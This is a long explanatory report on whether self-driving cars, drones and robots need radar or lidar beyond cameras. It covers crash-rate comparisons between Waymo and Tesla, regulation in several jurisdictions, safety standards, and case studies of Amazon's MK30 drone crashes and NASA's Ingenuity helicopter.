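Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because other drivers often hit a Waymo from behind, which its sensors can do little to prevent. Good perception could explain the drop in single-vehicle crashes, since a car that detects a wall can avoid it, but so could the absence of drunk, tired or speeding drivers. Sober, rested people who keep to the speed limit rarely hit walls either.

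### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo's figures come from its own researchers, but an independent study mostly supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. That result rests on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. IIHS also found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

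The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The 35% and 90% figures can both be right because they measure different outcomes over different periods, but they suggest that Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is much larger for serious crashes than for minor ones.

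Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark without the adjustment for unreported crashes. That adjustment is open to criticism because it relies on a national estimate and makes the human record look worse.

The limits on where Waymo drives matter more. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that its cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, who can't be excluded because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo says it has too few miles to tell whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

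Insurers want more data before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, is asking for credible data on how often claims occur, how much they cost and what caused them. The data on causes would also be the most useful for judging sensors.

### Tesla's robotaxis beside Waymo's

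Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in mid-2025, is a better comparison because some of its cars have no driver either. Motorhead counts 43 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA from July 2025 through September 2026. A safety monitor was in the front seat in 19 of them, and the other 24 involved driverless cars, which Tesla began using in January 2026.

Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometers (about 2 million miles) by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Motorhead reports one injury crash involving these cars.

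| | Tesla, driverless | Waymo, driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | About 2 million | 271.3 million |
| Injury crashes | 1 | About 182 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.01–2.8 | 0.58–0.78 |

Tesla's injury crash rate is slightly lower than Waymo's, but it is based on a single crash, so a second would double it. The true rate could be anywhere from a small fraction of Waymo's to four times as high.

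Counting every reported crash gives a larger sample but a worse measure. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, nearly all with monitors aboard, and concluded that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers. The eightfold figure compares every contact Tesla had to report with a rate for more serious human crashes. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes some of Tesla's minor crashes, including a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph and a pothole hit at 5 mph.

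IIHS judged that only 22% of the driverless-car crashes it examined were serious enough for a person to report. At that rate, about three of Tesla's 14 crashes would qualify. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would also have about three over 800,000 miles. The share is probably higher for Tesla, because in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents. Tesla's robotaxis may therefore have crashed more often than people do, but probably not eight times as often. The monitors also prevented an unknown number of crashes, so the cars alone would have crashed more.

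Tesla's driverless cars had roughly half as many crashes per mile after July as before. Motorhead also describes them as getting less safe, because their crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but their mileage rose faster. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the driverless mileage that Tesla claimed in July. Nine crashes had occurred by the end of that month, and 15 more occurred over roughly the next 1.5 million miles. The first nine also show that Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" did not mean the cars had no crashes.

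Five of the 43 crashes involved neither the cameras nor the driving software, because a remote operator was steering the car, usually after it had stopped and couldn't continue by itself. Waymo's remote staff advise the car but do not steer it, and Motorhead found no crash reports from Waymo or Zoox in which a remote operator was driving.

### Why these rates do not isolate the sensors

If Tesla's robotaxis turn out to have twice as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's, the cause could be the missing lidar and radar, but it could also be differences in software, Waymo's many more years of driverless operation or its detailed maps of every city it serves. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla also mapped its Austin zone and trained the software on particular streets there, despite Musk's claim that the system needs no such preparation. A low crash rate in Austin would therefore be weak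 evidence of how the same cameras would perform in an unfamiliar city.

The two companies also choose when and where to drive. Loynds reports that Tesla once ended its driverless Cybercab service in Austin at 11 p.m. but now runs robotaxis around the clock. Human crash rates are higher late at night, when cameras also have the least light, so closing early would lower a camera-only fleet's crash rate without improving its perception.

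Waymo's published crash rates combine all generations of its hardware and software, so they cannot be used to compare its newest cars with the previous generation, which had more cameras and lidars. Data from other companies that use lidar, such as Zoox, could help show how much crash rates vary among cars with similar sensors. But these companies do not publish their driverless mileage, and NHTSA does not require it.

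Comparing the types of crashes that fleets have does not require mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) calculates the share of each crash type for every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. If a camera-only fleet had an unusually large share of collisions with stationary objects at night, it would be reasonable to suspect its sensors. However, the study covers 2021 to 2024, before Tesla's robotaxis started, and crash shares cannot show whether one fleet crashes more often than another.

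### The same model with and without radar

A better comparison is between cars of the same model. The last Model 3 and Model Y cars with radar were nearly identical to the first ones without it, and they kept using their radar until the August 2022 software update. For about 15 months, the two groups differed mainly in whether they used radar. The update also allows a comparison of the same cars, with the same owners, before and after they switched to using only cameras.

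No regulator, insurer or safety-rating body appears to have published crash rates for either comparison. NHTSA came closest in its phantom braking investigation, but its summary combines the two groups. Tesla's answers to the agency's July 2026 questions could provide some of the missing data if they become public.

Insurers could make this comparison. They know which cars they cover and how many claims each has had, and a car's identification number helps narrow down when it was built. Results for a whole model year would not be enough, because the 2021 cars include both camera-only and multi-sensor cars.

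Neither comparison would be perfect. Tesla limited some features on the first cars without radar and kept changing the software on both groups. People also drove most of the miles themselves, so radar could affect the claims only through automatic braking and occasional use of Autopilot. Finding no difference would therefore not settle whether a driverless car needs radar, but it would be much better evidence than a comparison between Tesla and Waymo.

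### What a decisive comparison would need

The number of miles needed depends on how precisely researchers can identify the crashes a sensor might have prevented. Suppose a car misses or misjudges an object in a fifth of all injury crashes, and radar would prevent half of those. Radar would then reduce injury crashes by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence, researchers would need about 1,500 injury crashes in the group without radar. At Waymo's crash rate, each group would have to drive about 2.2 billion miles.

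If researchers could identify the crashes caused by missed objects, they would need only about 47 of them in the group without radar, which would take 350 million miles of driving. A hundred thousand private cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, cover that distance in less than four months. Researchers could identify those crashes only if the cars recorded what each sensor detected and when. The NTSB found that Ford's cars recorded only part of this. Measuring the benefit in fog alone would take far more driving, because fog is rare.

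The two groups would also need the same car model, the same software apart from the part that reads the radar, and the same mix of roads, weather and times of day. Random assignment would achieve most of this. In August 2022, Tesla could have sent the update that switched off radar to a randomly chosen half of its radar-equipped cars and updated the rest a few months later. It would have needed to decide in advance which crashes to count, publish the miles driven by each group, and stop early if one group was clearly crashing more.

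## What regulators require of the sensors

No US federal rule specifies which sensors a car must have for driver assistance or driverless operation, so Tesla did not need the government's permission to stop fitting radar in 2021. A regulator that wants more control over such a removal can specify the required sensors, set a test that every car must pass, require the carmaker to justify its choice before sale, or act on defects afterward.

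Suppose a car can no longer detect a stopped truck in fog because its maker removed the radar. A rule requiring radar would keep that car off the market, even if regulators had not considered fog. But the same rule would allow a car whose software ignores the radar's detection of the truck. A performance test would keep the first car off the market only if the test included driving in fog.

A regulator who demands a safety argument can ask how the car copes with fog and reject a weak answer, but this check depends on the carmaker's evidence and on someone thinking of fog. Defect law can address problems nobody foresaw, but it usually takes effect only after crashes, and only if investigators learn of the crashes and work out what they have in common.

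### The US standard for automatic braking

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the standard's main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

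Carmakers may meet these demands with any sensors. A maker that has removed radar can try to pass the night tests with better cameras, headlights or software, and if that isn't enough, it has a reason to put radar back. The standard also covers false alarms. In one test the car drives over a steel plate, which reflects radar strongly, so a car with a poor radar can fail too.

The standard is much tougher than the earlier government test, in which cars approached a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph. But the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia were going faster than 70 mph. At that speed, the standard would require a car to brake but not to avoid the crash.

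The tests omit other hazards. The vehicle ahead must be in the test car's lane and face the same way, which excludes a truck crossing the road, as at Williston, and the end of a barrier, as at Mountain View. Testers also do not run the tests in rain, fog or smoke, or while driving toward a low sun. A camera-only car could therefore pass every test and still fail in glare or fog, conditions in which NHTSA is investigating Teslas' performance.

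On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major carmakers' deadline for meeting the automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency does not break down the results by sensor, so they do not show whether camera-only cars did worse.

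The proposal would also add procedures to check that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. These checks could reveal that a car fails to detect a blocked camera. They would be less useful for fog, since a camera in fog is working normally.

The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finalizes the change, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment. The carmakers' main trade group sued over the standard in January 2025, and the court has paused the case while the government reconsiders the rule. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group pointed out that the government is meanwhile speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

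### Federal rules for driverless cars

FMVSS 127 tests one emergency function, and no equivalent federal standard tests whether a driverless car perceives the road well enough to drive. Most of the government's recent work has been to remove rules that assume a human driver, as Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes.

In March 2026, NHTSA proposed exempting driverless cars without manual controls from its standards for windshield wipers and defrosters, because nobody inside needs to see out. Tesla's forward cameras also look through the windshield, so on a car like Tesla's, standards meant to protect a person's view protect the cameras' view too. Under the exemption, a maker would still have good reason to keep that glass clear, but the standards would no longer require it.

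NHTSA's June proposal on brakes has a similar gap. It would require a driverless car to stop within the same distance as any other car once its brakes engage, but it doesn't cover whether the software applies them at the right moment, which NHTSA calls "an independent question".

The agency has also withdrawn AV STEP, the previous administration's proposed voluntary program for overseeing driverless cars. Safety groups had objected that a voluntary program was not comprehensive enough, and industry comments suggested that few companies would join. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules specifically for driverless cars. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how these cars behave on the road. Such rules would probably leave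 the choice of sensors to the maker, as FMVSS 127 does.

For now, the main federal check on a car's perception is defect law. NHTSA can investigate any pattern of failures, whatever sensors the cars have. In May 2026 it opened a case on Avride, a driverless-car company, over crashes in Texas. One concern was how the cars respond to stationary objects that partly block the lane.

These cases depend on crash reports, which leave out a lot. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA about near misses, as two senators complained in a letter published by Senator Markey's office. If removing radar doubled a fleet's near misses but raised its crashes by only 5%, the reports would barely reflect the change. NHTSA has described the reports as an early-warning mechanism, not a basis for comparing companies.

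The process is also slow. The low-visibility investigation of Tesla was apparently still open three years after the death in Rimrock.

### State bills that would name the sensors

New Jersey could become the first state to specify which sensors a driverless car must have. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year pilot program for these cars. Section 4 requires every car in the program to have a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the car can avoid them while coming to a safe stop.

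New Jersey's proposed sensor rule would in practice require lidar and radar on vehicles at Level 4 and above, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. Tesla's robotaxis would not qualify. The rule would not affect Tesla's driver-assistance system, which is below Level 4.

Besides listing parts, the bill requires the other sensors to work without the cameras. A merged network that keeps only the radar points that match something in the camera image, like some that Zhou and colleagues tested, would probably not comply. But the bill does not set a test, and it leaves open whether the lidar and the radar must each track obstacles alone or only together. It covers cameras that fail, but does not specify what the car must do in the harder case, when the cameras appear to be working but miss a pedestrian.

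Nor would the rule have kept out Uber's test car, which had all three kinds of sensor when it killed Elaine Herzberg.

The bill's other main safeguard is weak. Before a car can operate without a human driver, its maker must complete 50,000 miles on New Jersey roads without a major incident that was the car's fault. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 3.7 injury crashes per million miles. If a major incident means an injury crash, a system that caused them at ten times that rate would still have about a 16% chance of passing. Rare failures in fog would be even less likely to show up. This is a good argument for naming specific sensors, because legislators can't drive enough miles to measure how safe a car is, but they can check its parts list.

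The argument against the bill is that a law cannot easily keep up with technology. If cameras alone become good enough, New Jersey would be making companies buy equipment they don't need. But Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of driverless cars, told The Verge that camera-only technology is not yet "up to the challenge" of driving around the clock on most New Jersey roads. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist, denied that he was targeting Tesla. The Next Web reports that the company was lobbying lawmakers and had emailed its New Jersey customers, urging them to oppose the bill.

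The Senate Transportation Committee adopted this version in May 2026. The Assembly's matching bill went to the Appropriations Committee on June 1, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026), and neither chamber appears to have passed its bill since.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10473* would allow driverless cars in Albany and Rensselaer counties until July 2028. Its definition of a "fully autonomous vehicle" requires two or more kinds of sensing that still work if the cameras fail. Camera-only cars would therefore not get the new permission to drive without a human, though the bill would not ban them outright. Another bill before the State Senate has nearly the same definition.

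### What the UN rules require when a sensor fails

In Europe, a national authority must certify that a car model meets the rules before it can be sold, a step called type approval, whereas carmakers in the United States certify their own cars. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations forum whose regulations apply across Europe, in Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a highway and the driver may look away until the car asks for help. The regulation sets what the sensors must achieve without naming any type of sensor. For example, a car limited to 60 km/h (37 mph) must detect traffic at least 46 meters ahead. With half a second to react, it can stop in that distance by braking at just under 0.4 g. The car must also detect conditions that shorten its detection range and compensate,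 for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

The regulation also provides that a single perception error should not create a hazard, even if no part has broken. This comes close to requiring a second perception channel, because a lone camera could create a hazard by mistaking a truck for sky. A manufacturer could try to comply by running two networks on the same cameras, but it would have to convince the approval authority that the networks wouldn't make the same error. The first car approved under the regulation, the Mercedes-Benz S-Class, had cameras, radar and lidar.

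UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance, where the driver must keep watching, is less strict about sensors. The system must detect failures that affect its safe operation, including a blocked or misaligned sensor. It must then warn the driver and end the affected assistance safely. It does not need a backup sensor to keep driving, because the driver is expected to take over. A camera-only car can comply if it detects when its cameras are blocked and the driver responds in time.

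In June 2026 the same UN forum approved a global rule for fully automated driving. Drafts of the rule relied on a safety argument from the maker, tests, and monitoring of cars in use. They required the system to respond to its own faults by bringing the car to a safe state, and left the choice of sensors to the maker. The US delegation voted for it, but the rule has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking, a process Covington calls "lengthy and uncertain".

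### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The best-documented European decision on a camera-only system is the approval of FSD Supervised, the version of Tesla's driver assistance sold in Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on April 10, 2026, after 18 months of testing. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) identifies Regulation 171 as the main basis. According to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, RDW also used Article 39 of the EU's approval rules, which lets a country approve technology the common rules do not yet cover.

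The approval initially applied only in the Netherlands. Extending it to the whole EU requires a majority vote by a committee of member states, and RDW was still seeking that vote in June.

Tesla filed documents on more than 400 requirements. According to Electrek, the testing behind them covered more than 1.6 million kilometers on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 test-track scenarios. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that RDW did more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and that testing on tracks and public roads took over 3,000 hours and included extreme weather.

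On June 15, 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had told Swedish and Dutch regulators that cars on FSD go seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, a figure that rests on mismatched crash data. According to Landes in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved*, a Tesla slide also projected 32,000 lives saved. That projection assumed that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles and freight trucks.

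Ten of the 11 independent researchers whom Reuters consulted faulted Tesla's analysis. Koopman called it "full of marketing puffery". An official at Norway's road authority noted that Tesla had produced the figures itself, which makes them hard to check against official statistics. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted a university to verify the data. ETSC had already sent RDW questions about the approval in April (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

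RDW replied that it had not relied only on what Tesla provided. Its experts had checked how Tesla collected the data and independently reviewed the company's statistics. It had also used a different comparison, between test cars driving in Europe with FSD Supervised and recent Teslas without it.

Comparing new Teslas with other new Teslas answers much of the criticism, because it removes the errors that come from American crash categories and older cars. But RDW has not published the crash rates, citing commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the result.

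The comparison also can't show whether removing radar made the cars less safe, because recent Teslas have no radar whether or not they have FSD Supervised. A hazard that cameras miss in fog would affect both groups. RDW's tests in extreme weather are more relevant, but its explanation doesn't include the results.

RDW explains that its confidence rests largely on the driver. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because the system monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In June it gave the same reason but claimed only that the system was "at least as safe". Monitoring makes the human a better backup, so it is a sensible basis for approving driver assistance, but it would not support approving the same cameras in a car without a driver.

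RDW also now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By the time of RDW's June explanation, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometers with no "relevant incidents", a term RDW does not define. At the German rate of four road deaths per billion kilometers, ordinary drivers would have caused about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths would be weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

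### China after the Xiaomi crash

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 sedan using highway driver assistance hit a concrete barrier at roadworks in Anhui province, killing three people. The car was the standard version, which has no lidar. By Xiaomi's account, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car from 116 km/h (72 mph). The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within another one to three seconds. That was well short of the roughly six seconds a driver needs to react and stop from that speed.

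Xiaomi said the car's separate automatic braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. Lidar might have detected the barrier in the dark, but the software would also have had to brake for that kind of object.

In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" and not to test unfinished software on customers. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned to take effect in January 2027. The draft included performance tests and requirements for monitoring the driver, but it did not require lidar.

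Such tests can still favor lidar. If a car has to stop for unlit, unusual obstacles at highway speed, a maker with lidar can pass more easily than one that must train its cameras to recognize each kind of obstacle. But in Dongchedi's highway tests, the camera-only Teslas did much better than the other cars, some of which had lidar. A rule like New Jersey's would exclude a car like that, even though its results would satisfy a performance standard.

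### When two channels may share a safety requirement

Regulators who ask for a safety argument usually expect it to draw on engineering standards. One of these, ISO 26262, grades safety requirements for car electronics from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in situations where that could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it. An attentive driver can therefore lower the grade, which is one reason removing a sensor is easier to justify in a supervised car than in a driverless one.

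Developing software to grade D is difficult and expensive, especially when the software is a neural network. The standard lets engineers split a requirement between two channels. A grade D requirement to brake for obstacles could become two grade B requirements, one for a camera channel and one for a radar channel, or one grade C and one grade A. Each channel must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Engineers can then develop each channel less rigorously, but the limits on random hardware failures still apply to the whole function.

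To show that the two channels are independent, engineers look for anything that could make both fail. This may be a common cause, such as a shared power supply or a bug in code that both use, or a fault that spreads, as when a failing camera floods a shared computer with bad data and delays the radar. The engineers must remove or control any such link they find. Otherwise the shared parts have to meet grade D.

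A carmaker that removes the radar loses this division, and the camera channel has to meet grade D alone unless the maker pairs it with another channel. A second set of cameras with its own power supply and computer would protect against a broken part. But if both sets run the same network, a flaw in the network will make both fail. Two different networks would be better, although the pairs that Gottschalk and colleagues trained made many of the same mistakes.

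ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a camera that cannot see through fog has not malfunctioned. Two sets of cameras could be well isolated from each other's faults and still fail to detect the same truck at the same moment. ISO 21448 covers that risk. It too gives credit for two channels only if the manufacturer accounts for the failures they share.

Neither standard sets a maximum error correlation. Whether two channels are "sufficiently independent" is a judgment, which engineers usually support by analyzing the design rather than by taking measurements. This is understandable, because measuring a very low correlation takes a lot of testing, but it means that two assessors could disagree about the same pair of channels.

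UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles written under Koopman's lead, covers a maker's whole safety argument. The maker has to state its safety claims, the evidence for each, and why that evidence is good enough. It may use any sensors, but if it claims that two channels back each other up, it has to consider what could make both fail. It also has to keep the argument current as the vehicle changes, so if it later drops radar, every claim that relied on radar as the second channel needs new support.

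## Drones, a Mars helicopter and factory robots

Drone and robot engineers also decide which sensors to leave out, and some of their decisions have led to crashes that were investigated. Amazon removed a contact sensor from its delivery drones, and two of them later shut off their motors in midair. NASA flew a helicopter on Mars with very few sensors, and it worked well until it reached smooth sand. Makers of factory robots have mostly kept a separate safety sensor because industry standards encourage it.

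### Two Amazon drones that shut off in flight

On December 16, 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had dropped a package and was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 meters). The second did the same at 183 feet. No one was hurt.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the drones, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Bloomberg found more detail in other NTSB documents. Its report, republished as Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), says that the update made the drones' lidar easier for rain to confuse. The sequence was probably this:

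1. The lidar fires a pulse at the ground. From 66 meters up, the reflection takes about 0.44 microseconds to return.
2. Light that bounces off something close to the sensor, such as a raindrop, returns much sooner. If the software accepts this reflection as the ground, it calculates a height near zero.
3. The landing software treats a height near zero as touchdown.
4. The software cuts the motors, as it should after a real landing, because spinning propellers are dangerous to anyone nearby.

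The role of rain is in dispute. Bloomberg describes light rain during the flights, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The software update and the wrong altitude are better established, since both appear in the official cause. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), the NTSB told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

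Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had a lidar, plus two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of these three sensors detected it. At 217 feet both prongs would have been extended, so the motors would have kept running whatever the lidar reading. Ice or mud might jam both switches, but rain or a change to the lidar software can't push them in.

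Amazon has not explained why it removed the switches. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested the reason could be a change in how the company planned to deliver packages. The MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' yards, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet up. But the MK30 still had to land after each delivery and determine when it was safe to cut the motors.

### Amazon's reply and its fix

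Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. It said it had found other ways to replicate the switches' function, and that the MK30 is safer and more reliable than its predecessors. In a statement published by Chain Store Age, Amazon said it tests drones past their limits at a closed site and expects incidents there.

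Amazon has a point about the switches, since the crashes don't prove that a drone needs metal prongs. Its software could have rejected any reading that fell from 66 meters to zero faster than the drone can fall, or compared the lidar with air pressure or satellite positioning. But the crashes do show that the landing software let one wrong altitude indication stop every motor, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that "no single point of failure" can cause a loss of control.

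Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025, mainly, it said, because dust near Phoenix could also cause wrong altitude readings. Amazon told CNBC that the dust had never caused a safety issue. The Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude sensing on March 12, and flights resumed. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that a bad lidar reading can't cause a crash, but it declined to describe them. If the extra inputs are independent of the lidar, Amazon has restored in software much of what the switches provided.

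The MK30's later crashes seem to have other causes. DroneXL (2026) lists collisions with a construction crane, an internet cable and an apartment building. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that the FAA opened an investigation in November 2026 after an MK30 hit power lines and a garage near Detroit. These crashes were failures to avoid obstacles, so they provide little evidence about whether the landing fix works.

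DroneDJ says the MK30 relies solely on cameras, which conflicts with the NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed. The sensor that failed in Oregon was lidar, the one Tesla's critics most want on its cars. Amazon's mistake was to base an irreversible decision on a single type of sensor, and a camera used the same way could have failed too.

### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter weighed 1.8 kilograms and flew on Mars from April 2021 to January 2024. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so the helicopter had to navigate by itself. A black-and-white camera pointed at the ground, a laser measured height, and an inertial unit measured acceleration and rotation.

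The software picked out distinctive points on the ground, such as the edges of pebbles, and tracked how far they moved between images. The distance the helicopter travels is the shift in pixels times its height, divided by the focal length in pixels. Suppose the helicopter is 10 meters up, the focal length is 300 pixels, and a pebble shifts 3 pixels between images taken a thirtieth of a second apart. The helicopter has then moved 0.1 meters, so its speed is 3 meters per second.

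Smooth sand has few points to track, and one patch looks much like the next. If the software finds too few matches, it has to rely on the inertial unit, which calculates speed by adding up accelerations, so small errors accumulate. On Mars, misjudging the helicopter's tilt by one degree produces a false acceleration of about 0.065 meters per second squared. After 12 seconds, the speed estimate is off by nearly 0.8 meters per second.

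Ingenuity made an emergency landing on its 71st flight, in a part of Jezero Crater covered with sand ripples. On January 18, 2024, its operators sent it straight up to 12 meters to work out where it was. About 20 seconds after takeoff, the navigation software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter was back on the ground at 32 seconds, and its operators lost contact with it.

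NASA published its investigation's findings that December. Investigators had little data and could not rule out other explanations, but they thought it most likely that the navigation errors left the helicopter moving sideways too fast when it touched down on the slope of a ripple. It would then have pitched and rolled so abruptly that the loads snapped all four rotor blades, without the blades having to hit the ground.

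Ingenuity had three kinds of sensor, which mostly complemented each other and provided little backup. The laser measured height but not sideways speed. A Doppler radar could have measured speed over bare sand, and NASA used one to land the rover that carried Ingenuity to Mars, but that radar weighs more than the whole helicopter. Extra weight is hard to lift on Mars because the air is about 1% as dense as Earth's.

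Ingenuity's lightweight sensor set was a reasonable choice. NASA designed the helicopter to make up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground, and it made 72. It crashed after its operators had taken it well beyond the terrain they had designed its navigation system to handle. They accepted that risk because the helicopter had already completed its planned flights and could not hurt anyone.

In 2022 Ingenuity's inclinometer, which measured the helicopter's tilt before takeoff, stopped working. Engineers sent up a software patch that estimated the tilt from the inertial unit's accelerometers instead, and the helicopter went on to fly more than 40 times. The patch worked because accelerometers on a stationary helicopter measure the direction of gravity, as the inclinometer had. Over sand, no other sensor could provide the information that the camera normally did.

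### Why factory robots keep a separate stop

A warehouse robot may navigate with cameras and a neural network, but a separate device usually makes it stop for people. This is most often a safety laser scanner, a type of lidar that sweeps a flat plane near the floor. If anything enters a set zone in front of the robot, the scanner uses its own safety circuit to trigger a stop that the navigation software can't override.

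The zone can be small because the robot is slow. At 1.5 meters per second, a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 meters per second squared stops in 1.2 meters. A car at 70 mph needs about 87 meters, even if it reacts in half a second and brakes hard at 0.7 g. The scanner also doesn't have to identify what it detects. It can stop the robot for a person, a pallet or a piece of loose plastic, since an unnecessary stop wastes only a few seconds of work.

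ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the function that detects people to reach "performance level d". At this level, dangerous hardware failures must occur less than once per million hours. The standard also specifies objects the truck must detect, including an upright cylinder 70 millimeters wide that represents a leg.

It would be very hard to show by testing that a learned navigation system is this reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the robots would have to drive for about three million hours without one. That would take 1,000 robots more than four months of continuous driving. Each major retraining could require another test. With a separate scanner, the maker can retrain the navigation network without changing the part that protects people.

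Some robots use a contact stop instead, such as a bumper that cuts the drive when something presses it, on the same principle as Amazon's squat switches. A bumper works only at low speed, because the robot must stop before the bumper is fully compressed. Robot arms that work beside people can limit the force of contact. The limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for such robots, include 140 newtons for sustained pressure on the chest, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object.

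A scanner can miss a tabletop or a raised forklift tine too, because its beam passes underneath, so the robot depends on its other sensors to avoid them. Many robots also navigate with data from the same scanner, though the authority to stop remains separate from navigation.

### Safety cameras and humanoid robots

Cameras that cover a whole volume could fill the gaps above and below the scanner's beam. The German company SICK sells a 3D safety camera, the safeVisionary2, that reaches performance level c, one step below the level driverless trucks require for detecting people. On these trucks, it can therefore add protection against overhanging objects but can't replace the scanner. Unlike a Tesla's cameras, it measures distance by sending out infrared light and timing its return.

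Rules for learned safety functions are less settled. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to guard a machine that AI controls. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer could argue that this requirement does not cover a network that is no longer trained after sale, because its behavior does not "evolve".

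The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, specifies more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be. It was written mainly for robots that stay upright without power. Cutting the power is the usual safe response, but a humanoid can fall when that happens. If a rigid robot 1.75 meters tall tips over, its head hits the floor at about 16 mph, and it could land on anyone within 1.75 meters.

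A humanoid has to keep balancing while it stops, and it may need to crouch or sit before its motors switch off. The stop therefore depends on the balance software, which is often a learned network and is far more complicated than a relay that cuts power. A separate scanner can detect a person independently, but the robot's response still depends on that software.

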